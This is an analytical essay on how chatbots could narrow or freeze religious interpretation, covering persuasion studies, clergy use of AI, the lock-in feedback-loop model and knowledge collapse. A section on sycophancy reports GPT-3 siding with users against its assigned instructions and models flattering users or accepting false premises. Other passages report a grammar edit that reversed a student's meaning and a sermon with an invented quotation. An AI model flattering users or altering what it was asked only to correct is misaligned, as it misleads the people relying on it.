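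In a newer trial, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among those who relied heavily on the model than among those without it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the 27 or so heavy users chose how much to use the model, so the random assignment does not protect the comparison. Another model judged which side each essay took, and the researchers did not measure what the writers believed. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was.

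The same researchers had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models often changed the meaning, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A priest who asks a model only to tidy up a homily could likewise preach something slightly different from what he wrote.

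### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy, the flattery that preference training can encourage, has the opposite effect. Jakesch and colleagues saw an early example while building their assistant. If a participant argued firmly for one side, GPT-3's suggestions supported that side, whatever the researchers had told it to argue. To keep it arguing the assigned view, they had to insert a hidden reminder just before the participant's latest sentence. The models that accepted false assumptions in *IslamicLegalBench* behaved similarly.

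Suppose two Muslims rate how acceptable music is, from 0 for forbidden to 100 for fully permitted. One says 20 and the other 80, and a conversation with a model moves each of them a tenth of the way towards its answer. If the model answers 60 to both, they end at 24 and 78, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 54. If it agrees with each of them, neither moves. If it flatters them with more extreme versions of their own views, answering 10 and 90, they end at 19 and 81, and the gap grows to 62.

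How AI answers affect differences in belief probably depends on how people ask. "Is music permitted?" doesn't suggest a preferred answer, so a model will tend to give its usual one. Someone who writes that his imam forbids music, and that this seems extreme, is inviting the model to agree. The same model could therefore narrow differences among people who ask neutral questions and preserve or widen them among people who already know what answer they want.

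Kadous's fear of "more individualised" practice applies to the second group. Members of a community sometimes dislike its rules, and keeping them anyway is part of what they have in common. If a model helps each person avoid the rule he dislikes, one gives up the dawn prayer, another starts taking out loans at interest, and the congregation no longer shares either practice. This would be a loss to the community, but it is nearly the opposite of frozen interpretation.

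Sycophantic answers can still make beliefs more uniform if enough people want the same answer. Many Muslims in Britain would like to hear that they may take out an ordinary mortgage, which most jurists forbid because it charges interest. If a model's answers gave all of them that permission, their views would move away from those of their muftis and closer to one another's.

### Opinions and convictions

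Moving a slider after a 15-minute chat is very different from giving up a practice learnt in childhood. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because it was not controversial enough for people to have entrenched views. By contrast, a Shafi'i who has said the *qunut* beside his father since he was seven learnt it by doing it, and his family would notice if he stopped. He also hears it at the mosque every morning, so if a chatbot tells him it is unnecessary, the effect has to last despite that repetition.

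The evidence on strongly held beliefs is mixed. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a kind of belief that often has deep ties to religious and ethnic identity. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk the theory, substantially reduced their belief. But *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* found that short factual rebuttals rarely shifted beliefs that people held with great certainty, moral conviction or partisan loyalty. The second result is probably the better guide to religious conviction, since people can usually give up a theory about Jews without losing their congregation.

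Religious people also tend to consult several sources. In the surveys by Zheng and Law, the link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice was modest (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33) and arose mainly because religious people sought moral advice more often in general. A chatbot may therefore be only one of their many sources, which would weaken its influence. The samples were mostly Christian, though, with only eight participants who identified as Muslim and eight as Jewish.

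The feedback loop can work even if few convictions change. Much religious interpretation concerns small questions, such as whether to combine prayers when it rains or whether a new kind of bank account is allowed, and the person asking often has no view yet. He can keep his faith, his school of law and his mosque and still take the ruling from ChatGPT, and the advice experiments suggest that he often would. The second link is therefore fairly plausible for new or minor questions, but much less so for practices that a family and a congregation keep up together. Converts, and believers who live far from any congregation, have less of this support for keeping an old practice.

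Daily use might also have effects that a single conversation does not. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closest to testing repeated use. The researchers had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on personal, non-personal or open topics. At the start, they asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal matters. They report that emotional support from AI shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it. If religious questions work the same way, a month of asking ChatGPT could change whom believers turn to with their questions before it changes their beliefs.

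## How fewer questions to clergy could mean fewer new rulings

Muftis, rabbis and priests will receive fewer questions if believers take them to chatbots instead. Losing most of these questions may not matter much, since a mufti who has explained the rules on combining prayers hundreds of times learns little from explaining them again. But scholars have often made new rulings because somebody brought them a problem that their books did not cover. The third link of the feedback loop depends on whether such problems still reach clergy.

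### From a question to the lawbooks

Many historians used to think that Islamic law stopped developing in the Middle Ages. Safi (1990), in *Islamic Law and Society*, dates the start of its decline to the close of the fifth Islamic century, around 1100. Wael Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law, disputes the general picture. Hallaq (1994), in *From Fatwās to Furūʿ*, argues from Hanafi, Maliki and Shafi'i texts that jurists regularly added fatwas to the manuals of law and so kept the law up to date. (*Furūʿ* are the detailed rules that these manuals set out.)

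*Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law* (Hallaq, 2001) describes the roles of two jurists in this process. A mufti answers a question about a real dispute, and a jurist writing a manual later decides whether to include the answer. One example is a fatwa by Ibn Rushd, a jurist in Cordoba and the grandfather of the philosopher Averroes. A man had been wounded with a knife by an opponent. He and a relative went after the opponent but met the opponent's brother instead, and the man fatally wounded the brother while the relative held him. Asked whether the court could execute the killer before he recovered from his own wound, Ibn Rushd said it should wait, because if the killer died of that wound, his family would have a claim against the man who had stabbed him.

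In the sixteenth century the Maliki jurist al-Hattab put this fatwa into a commentary on Maliki law. He cut it from 248 words to 110, removing the names, the knife and other details that made no legal difference. The result was a general rule about killers who are themselves wounded.

Manual writers looked for problems that people in their own time commonly faced, and they left out fatwas that merely repeated settled doctrine. The manuals could therefore gain a rule from a single new question but not from any number of routine ones. Most of the questions in the fatwa collections that Hallaq examined came from judges and other muftis, who often asked because they recognized that a case was too hard for them.

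New rulings could also overturn old ones. The victim of a murder in Cordoba in 1122 left small children and adult male relatives. Established Maliki doctrine let the relatives seek the killer's execution, but Ibn Rushd ruled that they must wait until the children were old enough to choose between punishment and pardon. Students objected that a mufti had to follow the established doctrine. He replied that a mufti must not follow any doctrine unless he knows it to be sound. A model that repeated the most common Maliki opinion would have given the answer he rejected.

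Hallaq draws on jurists' own books, which are good evidence that new rulings entered the law. They are weaker evidence that the rulings kept pace with events, because the books would not record a problem that nobody brought to a mufti.

Jewish codes drew on responsa in a similar way. According to Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the *Shulchan Aruch* often quotes the responsa of the Rashba, a Spanish rabbi credited with more than 3,000 decisions. Isserles's notes often quote *Terumat HaDeshen*, by the fifteenth-century Austrian rabbi Israel Isserlein. The codes did not replace responsa, and according to the encyclopedia article *Responsa, Jewish*, case law has come to carry as much weight as the codes.

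Isserlein may also be an exception. Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century commentator, believed that Isserlein had made up the questions in *Terumat HaDeshen*. If so, a learned rabbi can develop the law without anyone consulting him, provided he can imagine what people would ask.

In the Catholic Church, a bishop or cardinal can send Rome a *dubium* (plural *dubia*), a formal question that usually invites a yes or a no. In 2021 the Vatican's doctrinal office answered no when asked whether the Church could bless same-sex unions. Five cardinals raised the subject again in 2023, and Pope Francis replied that priests should use pastoral judgement about requests for blessings. That December the office allowed priests to bless same-sex couples informally, though not their unions. Some dubia never get a formal answer, such as those that four cardinals sent Francis in 2016 about *Amoris Laetitia*.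 An ordinary Catholic's problem usually reaches Rome only if a priest and then a bishop pass it on.

### A thousand questions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the muftis of one city receive 1,000 questions a year, 20 of which each raise a different point that no jurist has settled. If a chatbot took over 800 of the questions, some of those 20 points might not reach the muftis.

| What the chatbot does | New points that scholars see |
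|---|---|
| Takes no questions | 20 |
| Takes 800 at random and refers none | 4 |
| Takes 800 at random and refers three-quarters of the new ones | 16 |
| Takes 800 routine questions only | 20 |

In the second case, the chatbot takes 80 per cent of all questions, including 16 of the 20 that raise new points. In the third, it passes 12 of those 16 to scholars, who already have the four it did not take. The muftis lose most of their questions in all three cases with a chatbot, but they lose most of the new points in only one. So the number of new rulings the city loses depends much less on how many questions the chatbot takes than on whether it recognises new points and passes them on.

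Believers may do some of this sorting themselves, since they may be more likely to check a chatbot's answer with their rabbi when the matter is strange or serious.

The table also assumes that only one person raises each new point. If ten people independently ask about the same new kind of bank account, and each has an 80 per cent chance of asking only the chatbot, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them asks a mufti (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For a problem that only one person has, the chance is 20 per cent. Scholars would probably still hear about cryptocurrency, but they would be more likely to miss the problems particular to one village or trade that give rise to local rulings.

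New cases are hard to recognise because they usually look like old ones. Someone who asks whether he may wear a particular medical sensor on the Sabbath could get a fluent answer based on rulings about light switches, with no sign that the sensor raises a different problem. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) tests a related skill. It scores 14 models on 120 Christian scenarios, covering primary, secondary and tertiary doctrine and pastoral application, to see whether they handle each kind appropriately. A model that can tell a core doctrine from a matter of prudence has part of the skill needed to know when to involve a pastor. But none of the four categories consists of new cases, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still fail to recognise them.

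A chatbot might also answer a new question correctly. The person asking would then lose little, but the answer would stay in a private chat, where manual writers could not find it and jurists could not dispute it.

### Clergy who use AI themselves

Even when a new question reaches a scholar, the scholar may ask a model and pass on its answer. Most of the evidence on clergy's use of AI concerns sermons. *From churches to chatbots* (Richter, 2026), a Reuters report, describes Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in California who built a custom version of ChatGPT on his own sermons. Other leaders in his church use it to write lessons, so it spreads one pastor's interpretation within a single congregation.

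In 2023, Josh Fixler, a rabbi in Houston, played his congregation a sermon and told them afterwards that AI had generated it. Richter reports that the sermon included a quotation attributed to the medieval philosopher Maimonides that he apparently never wrote. Fixler has not repeated the experiment.

Surveys differ on how common this is. Barna Group, an evangelical research firm, found that 24 per cent of American pastors use AI to write or edit sermons, up from 12 per cent in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). The apparent doubling may not be real, because WYSU's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) suggests that the 12 per cent may have been pastors who were comfortable with the idea, whether or not they did it. The Christian Post reported that nearly two-thirds of church leaders who prepare sermons use AI in the process, but that survey came from groups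 that promote AI to churches, and "in the process" could include minor tasks such as looking up a date.

None of these surveys examined the sermons themselves. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed the text of other kinds of documents to estimate how much of it was written with help from language models. By late 2024 the figure was about 18 per cent for consumers' financial complaints, up to 24 per cent for corporate press releases and nearly 14 per cent for United Nations press releases. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for sermons, fatwas or responsa.

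Interpreting scripture is closer to issuing a ruling than editing text is, and Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* suggests that pastors see a difference. Still, 36 per cent of pastors in Barna's survey use AI for biblical or theological research. The theologian Brad East, quoted in Michigan Public's version of the report that WYSU published, wants pastors to keep doing such work themselves, because "the drudgery is part of the point". The same applies to jurists. Ibn Rushd could depart from Malik's doctrine because he knew the arguments behind it, and a mufti who had read only a model's summary would have less reason to doubt the doctrine.

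### Who decides what believers see

A chatbot's operator decides whether it refers users to a scholar, and to which one. Mohammad Taha Ali, a postgraduate student, calls this kind of power "infrastructure authority" in *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, an opinion piece for Middle East Forum. He means influence over religious conduct that comes from managing access to religious knowledge rather than from interpreting it. He argues that a platform that ranks and filters answers may shape faith as much as a commentary on scripture does, and that companies are replacing states as the main regulators.

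The first claim is plausible, but the second goes too far. Ali himself mentions that Saudi and Qatari religious services have adopted AI while keeping scholars in charge of it. In Turkey, a June 2025 law lets the Diyanet ban Qur'an translations that do not comply with its interpretation of Islam (DW, *Turkish authority granted power to censor Quran translations*, 2025). A chatbot can translate a verse on request, which makes such a ban harder to enforce. But a Turkish court blocked some content from Grok in July 2025 after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, so states can also put pressure on AI companies.

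The Diyanet's influence also depends on whether chatbots stick to its rulings when users argue with them. Koru tried to argue two chatbots out of the official answer, and relates his test to a wider disagreement about language models. Some writers, including Dan Williams and Jerusalem Demsas, expect the models to bring people back towards expert opinion, while the sociologist Zeynep Tüfekçi expects them to weaken institutions further. If users can argue a chatbot out of a ruling, the ruling will not hold for people determined to escape it. If they can't, chatbots could restore some of the authority that the Diyanet has lost to religious orders and YouTube clerics. Koru's arguments with two chatbots cannot settle this for a country, but they illustrate a problem for new rulings either way. The Diyanet's scholars will never hear a believer's best argument against the official answer, even though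 they might need to consider it.

The companies, by contrast, hold an enormous record of what believers are asking. OpenAI could in principle find out which new problems are troubling Muslims in Jakarta this month, something a mufti there could not do. Muhammadiyah is better placed than the mufti because it runs ChatHPT and knows which topics its users raise.

### How AI could lead to more rulings

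AI might also give scholars more time. Barna Group's *New Research* found that organising events, managing staff and administration dominate pastors' calendars, although pastors find preaching, teaching and training others more meaningful. They mostly use AI for the less rewarding tasks, but the hours saved may not go into study. Axios' *Meet chatbot Jesus* (2025) describes churches turning to AI as their staff shrinks, and in those churches the saved hours may only make up for the loss of a colleague.

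Scholars can also use AI for legal research. In a 2025 book reviewed by IslamOnline, Samar Hammouda al-Sa'afi accepts generative AI for collecting information and arranging evidence, but reserves ijtihad and the fatwa itself for people. Her tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar programs found errors of method, distorted texts and fabrications. Yasser al-Fiqi, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Development of Contemporary Fiqh Reasoning*, is more hopeful that software can support ijtihad by extracting legal principles from texts. Harel's use of AI to start work on a new case is a small example of this.

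AI might help most by finding forgotten opinions. Hallaq observes that legal change more often meant defending a less authoritative opinion than a new one. Ibn Taymiyya's view of triple divorce was a minority opinion for about six centuries before Egyptian law adopted it. A jurist with a searchable library of neglected manuscripts could find other such opinions, and Longbeard's scanning in Rome could help Catholic theologians do the same. *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) quotes Longbeard's founder, Sanders, as saying that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". Sanders has a commercial interest in that claim, however, and spreading a teaching widely does not develop it.

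Some scholars want AI to reduce disagreement. Ali Jamil Khalaf (2025), of the University of Diyala in Iraq, lists faster access to legal texts and more unified juristic opinion among AI's benefits, though he insists that AI cannot replace human ijtihad. A tool built to unify opinion could help jurists produce many more fatwas, with much less disagreement among them.

New technology could also raise new questions faster than chatbots divert them from clergy. AI has already prompted rulings in Egypt and Indonesia, a responsum from American Conservative rabbis and part of a papal encyclical. Suppose the number of new points in the invented city rose from 20 to 100 a year, and the chatbot still handled 80 per cent of them without referring any to scholars. Scholars would see 20 a year and produce as many new rulings as before, but the other 80 points would go without one.

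No study has yet measured a fall in new rulings. Christianity Daily reported that 65 per cent of pastors worry that AI could displace their spiritual guidance, but this does not show whether new rulings have declined. Counting all fatwas would not be enough either, because a mufti could issue four-fifths fewer and still make as many new rulings. Researchers would have to read fatwas from before and after late 2022, judge which ones settled something new, and allow for the earlier effect of websites. Ruth Tsuria, in SSRC's *Technology as a Challenge to Authority* (2025), recalls finding with Heidi Campbell that many rabbis had begun to judge their authority by how many questions they answered online. Those rabbis would soon notice if they received fewer questions, but could easily miss a drop in questions that raise new problems.

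## How answers feed back into the next model: a mathematical model of lock-in

If muftis and rabbis make fewer new rulings, the next language models will have fewer to learn from. The feedback loop closes when developers train new models on text and ratings from people whom earlier models have already influenced. The most developed account of how this could go wrong is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper combines a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chats. Its hypothesis is that the loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. The mathematics largely holds under the paper's assumptions, but some of these fit religion badly, and the evidence from real chats is mixed.

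### Counting the same evidence twice

In the mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate a number. Muslims face this kind of problem when they work out the direction of Mecca for prayer, which from London is about 119 degrees clockwise from north. Suppose a hundred London Muslims each take a compass reading every week. The random errors in the readings cancel out over time, so anyone who kept averaging their own readings would eventually get as close to the right bearing as they liked.

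The model then adds a chatbot that collects everyone's current estimate and returns a combined one. Each person averages the chatbot's estimate with his own readings, giving it more weight if more evidence seems to lie behind it. One man's readings so far average 125 degrees. He tells the chatbot, gets back 122, and takes this as independent support. But some of the evidence behind the 122 is his own, so he has counted it twice. The next week he reports a more confident estimate, and the chatbot passes the double counting on to everyone else.

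Qiu and colleagues give each participant a private belief, which is the average of his own readings, and an aggregate belief, which combines those readings with what he has heard. Other participants see only the aggregate belief. Each belief has a level of confidence, which one can think of as the number of readings that seem to support it (formally, it is the precision, one divided by the variance). In every round, confidence changes as follows:

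new confidence = own readings so far + trust × the other party's last stated confidence

A participant who gives another a trust weight of 1 accepts the other's stated confidence in full, and one who gives a weight of 0 ignores it. At a weight of 0.1, a claim to have 50 readings counts as five. The trust matrix is the table of everyone's weights for everyone else. The *N* participants are one AI and *N* − 1 users. The AI gives each user the weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI the weight λ₂. Users do not talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues interpret λ₁ as the strength of preference training.

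### The threshold

One unit of the AI's confidence returns to it as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units after one round trip, because each of the *N* − 1 users adds λ₂ of it to his own confidence and the AI then takes λ₁ of that from each user. If this product is below 1, the returning amount shrinks towards zero with each round trip, but if it is above 1, the amount grows each time and eventually outweighs the new readings. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief reaches the truth when the product is 1 or less, and that when it is above 1 the chance of anyone reaching the truth is zero.

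With *N* = 101 and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). Any higher weights would lock the group in, even if each side still discounted the other's confidence by almost nine-tenths.

The product also grows with the number of users, so a million users would need weights of only about 0.001. Taken literally, this would put ChatGPT far beyond the threshold already. Qiu and colleagues add in a footnote that people trust each member of a large group less, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. This matters because if the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would shrink to λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if users gave the AI more credit than it claimed. Similarly, one person with a private chatbot (*N* = 2) locks in only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1. Qiu and colleagues suggest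 that personalising models only shrinks the echo chamber to a single user, but in their own model it also makes the threshold much harder to reach.

So it matters whether a language model grows more confident each time it meets the same claim. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which they had trained to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no answer from reports of varying reliability. They then added reports that only repeated an existing observation and quoted the model's own last estimate. After eight of these, the estimates had moved by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 50 per cent into 73 per cent, although the models had received no new evidence. Most of the movement came in the first four rounds, after which it levelled off. The models overcounted repetition,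 but their confidence didn't grow without limit as it does above the threshold in Qiu and colleagues' model.

Extra training that rewarded the models for not shifting when a report added nothing new cut the movement by about 90 per cent. The method requires every report to state its source. Hadith scholars have long held themselves to the same rule. Many people transmitted the Prophet's saying that actions are judged by intentions, but they all got it through Yahya ibn Sa'id, so scholars class it as a solitary report. Web pages rarely come with such a chain of transmission. Developers usually remove duplicate pages from their training data, but a blog post that paraphrases ChatGPT will look like another independent opinion.

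### Why early readings keep their weight

A simplified version with one number shows why new evidence stops mattering. Let ρ (rho) be the square root of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. It is a square root because a round trip takes two rounds. In each round, the group multiplies its pooled confidence by ρ and adds its readings so far. Earlier readings are therefore multiplied by ρ more times. When ρ is above 1, the long-run share of the total weight held by a reading from round *r* is proportional to ρ⁻ʳ, and the first ten rounds together permanently hold 1 − ρ⁻¹⁰ of that weight.

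| ρ | Weight held by the first ten rounds | The final belief is as accurate as a plain average of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 39% | 41 rounds |
| 1.2 | 84% | 11 rounds |
| 1.5 | 98% | 5 rounds |
| 2 | 99.9% | 3 rounds |

Weights of 0.12 among 101 participants give ρ = 1.2. After a century of readings, that group would know no more than if it had stopped after 11 weeks. The last column is calculated as (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1). Below the threshold, double counting does little harm to the answer. At ρ = 0.8, the group eventually counts nearly every reading five times. Because it counts them equally, the average still approaches the truth, but the group is too sure of it.

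The published theorem mistakenly states its result for the private belief, which depends only on a person's own readings and so approaches the truth whatever the chatbot does. Qiu and colleagues must mean the aggregate belief, which the proof uses. The proof also gives a steeper decline for later readings than the paper's update rule implies. The shares in the table follow from the update rule, and the conclusion is the same either way.

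Lock-in can be reversed in this model if users lose enough trust in the AI. Suppose ρ is 1.2 for 50 rounds, then falls to 0.8 because users trust the AI less. The inflated confidence now shrinks by a fifth every round, and after about 30 more rounds the honest readings outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, and they extend their proof to trust that changes slowly, but only if the loop stays above the threshold. Nothing in the model makes trust fall, so a man with a thousand readings that average 119 degrees goes on deferring to a chatbot that answers 124.

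### A simulation with 100 artificial people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One claimed that population decline is good for future generations. Another claimed that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority received beliefs from the group and recommended one, and the simulated people revised their views according to a preset level of trust in the authority. A larger model then placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

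On all four topics, the group's views converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Views on Ginsburg began in two camps with an average near the middle, but after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

In one example of double counting, a simulated person held that Ginsburg's refusal to retire was selfish, and the authority replied with the same sentence. The simulated person treated this as "the authority's confirmation" and moved on to the view that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

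The extreme outcomes may be due as much to the instructions as to the feedback loop. The prompt told the simulated people not to call the issue complex, to take an unambiguous stance and to state it in under ten words, so none of them could conclude that scholars differ and that they need not choose. A run with the same instructions and an authority whose view never changed would have helped to separate the two causes.

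It is also doubtful that language models update their beliefs as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people in the UK who revised their opinions on three topics after reading Reddit comments. The models overrepresented neutral positions, shifted more often than people but by less, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing they were. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. Qiu and colleagues took their starting beliefs from Reddit, but models did all the updating. If models lean towards neutrality by default, the instructions become a likelier cause of the extremes.

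### Looking for the loop in real chats

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, which CEFE AI also uses. It contains a year of chats by 167,062 people. Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection bias, which is hard to accept because all its users had agreed to be recorded.

A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the chats, such as "climate change" or "government". A clustering program arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the trunk. To measure diversity, the researchers took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. The larger this branch usually is, the less related the concepts are. The score runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely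 tied to morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Diversity of moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Over the year, users of GPT-4 | Fell |
| Over the year, users of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose |
| At three dates when the site switched to a new version | Trend turned downwards each time |
| The heaviest users, after version switches | Fell, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07) |

When the researchers included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. They repeated the test on the heaviest users with six versions of the measure, and all six showed a decline, but only two were significant at the usual 5 per cent level (*p* = 0.030 and 0.035). Neither would stay significant under a strict correction for running six tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.008, though that correction is too harsh for measures that overlap this much.

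The downward turns at version switches are the most striking result, since most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, and any of them could change what people type. OpenAI's documentation listed September 2021 as the end of the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so in those versions the loop could have run only through later stages such as preference training. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and write that they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

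The measure also tracks topics, not opinions. Four Muslims from four different schools who all ask about the *qunut* would score as nearly identical, while one man who asks about the *qunut*, his mortgage and his mother's funeral would score as diverse. If every Muslim in WildChat had adopted the same ruling on each question, this test could have missed it completely.

### Knowledge collapse and model collapse

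Qiu and colleagues are mainly concerned with false beliefs. A related problem, *knowledge collapse*, can happen without any. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) attributes the term to Peterson and defines it as language models reducing knowledge to an ever narrower set of ideas. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes how this happens. Models produce text close to what is typical in their training data, people who rely on them mostly read that typical material, and what those people write then trains the next model. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that chatbots and search summaries are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries, so people are less likely to meet views outside the narrow set. Knowledge collapse is closer to the worry about religion, because Ibn Taymiyya's opinion on triple divorce could stay in print and most Muslims might still never hear it.

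Measurements so far do not show models' answers steadily narrowing. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that the answers have generally become more varied over time and that retrieval increases this variety, but also that they reflect knowledge in English more than knowledge in local languages. An Indonesian who asks about a custom in his own province may therefore get an answer drawn mostly from English pages, even as answers in general become more varied.

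In another model of knowledge collapse, AI does work that people used to do, nobody replenishes the shared knowledge that the work produced, and both people and machines eventually have less to draw on. For example, a mufti might stop working through hard cases. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews this model and agrees that the danger is real, but not that collapse is inevitable. The result depends on how sharply people cut their own effort as AI improves, which the model does not measure, and on the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself. For religious law, researchers would need to measure how much less jurists study once they have a chatbot.

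Both ideas borrow their vocabulary from *model collapse*, a finding about machines alone. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when models learn repeatedly from their own output, their answers become less diverse and eventually stop resembling the original text. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, explain part of the cause with a die. A die rolled ten times may never show a 2, and if someone then reweights it to match those rolls, it never will. The chance that at least one of the six faces is missing after ten rolls is about 73 per cent. Rare opinions are the most likely to disappear this way.

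According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the original demonstration of model collapse used OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. Model collapse is no longer a good forecast for the leading systems. Druck and Smith report that as many AI-written articles as human-written ones are now being published, yet the best models have continued to improve. Developers also add new text to their old data instead of replacing it. Someone who adds ten die rolls to a record of a thousand will not lose the 2s already in it. However, chance still affects whether opinions that were barely in the record survive.

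### One model for everyone, or several local ones

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models learning differently. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and repeatedly averages his belief with those of the people around him. An AI averages the whole population's beliefs, weighting each group by how heavily it features in the training data, and people mix its output into their own views. Beliefs converge on one value with or without the AI, so the model can show whose evidence the final consensus reflects but not whether AI destroys disagreement.

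When a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves, training the AI too heavily on the majority always makes the consensus less accurate. The threshold is a training weight of π²/(π² + 1) on the majority, where π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. For a majority twice as large, that is 80 per cent. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the two groups are moderately separate. If they are barely separate, it overcorrects, and if they hardly mix, the AI amplifies the minority's errors.

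In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, some fixed choices of training weights reliably improve on having no AI across the range of societies they consider, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. The model also includes local information sources, each drawing on the group that knows a topic first-hand and influencing mainly that group. These sources improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with one global AI makes it worse on at least one.

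A neighbourhood mufti is a local source of this sort, since he hears mostly from one community and mostly answers it. This is the best theoretical support for the view that something is lost when ChatGPT replaces him. But the argument assumes that only local people have first-hand evidence, which is true of how a village's farmers share their harvest but not of what the four schools hold about rain, since a jurist in Cairo knows that as well as one in Kano.

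### How well the mathematics fits religion

The direction of Mecca suits Qiu and colleagues' model because anyone can check it with a compass, but no instrument can settle whether a Hanafi in Lahore may join two prayers in the rain. Muslim jurists have long disagreed about whether such a question has one right answer, known to God, or whether every qualified jurist who reasons properly is right. It is therefore unclear what converging on a false belief would mean for most disputed rulings.

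The weights do not depend on whether a reading is correct, though. Suppose the readings are fresh interpretations by jurists and each round is a new generation of models. Above the threshold, the earliest interpretations keep most of the weight and later ones hardly count. If developers retrained their models twice a year and ρ were 1.2, the first five years of interpretation would permanently hold 84 per cent of the weight. This is close to what people mean by frozen interpretation, and the advantage would go to whoever wrote most online in those years.

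The theorem also applies to groups without any AI, which weakens the claim that AI is a special danger. Eleven friends who each give every other friend's confidence a weight of 0.1 are at the threshold (10 × 0.1 = 1), and a twelfth would take them past it. If the model were accurate, every village congregation would have locked in centuries ago. Some villages are set in their ways, but interpretation has kept changing, so people must discount what their neighbours repeat more than the model allows, or notice when it clashes with their own experience. They might do the same with a chatbot, though that may be harder because a man who knows that his brother-in-law got an opinion from the imam probably has no idea where ChatGPT got its answer.

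Developers also control how much a model learns from its users. They filter web pages, license books and pay people to write and rate answers, all of which can keep λ₁ low for religious questions. No public estimate of λ₁ seems to exist. A mufti paid to rate answers may reason for himself and supply a fresh reading, or he may look the question up on ChatGPT and repeat its answer.

Sacred texts also restrain the loop. Every new model learns from the same Qur'an, Talmud and canon law, which earlier models' output cannot alter. Classical works of law also record disagreements among jurists, so a model trained on them learns that there is more than one view. But these texts restrain the loop only while they keep a fair share of the training text. If classical works made up a tenth of a model's religious training text and everything else tripled, their share would fall below 4 per cent.

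### Libraries that freeze without a loop

Some religious chatbots, such as retrieval-based systems with a closed library, do not learn from believers, which protects them from one kind of loop. Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,019 questions, mostly of the "which is best?" sort. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The researchers turned its answers into articles, added these to the pages, and asked again. In 79.6 per cent of the simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Even one self-written article could start the process, because models cited their own text more often than other pages of similar quality. When the researchers added no self-written articles, the answers stayed varied.

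The simulations leave out the new articles people would keep writing, so they probably exaggerate the speed of lock-in. A religious chatbot that searches the open web still runs this risk, because users post its answers there. Muhammadiyah's ChatHPT draws on the movement's own rulings, so it resembles the simulations with no model-written articles, as long as nobody adds its output to the library.

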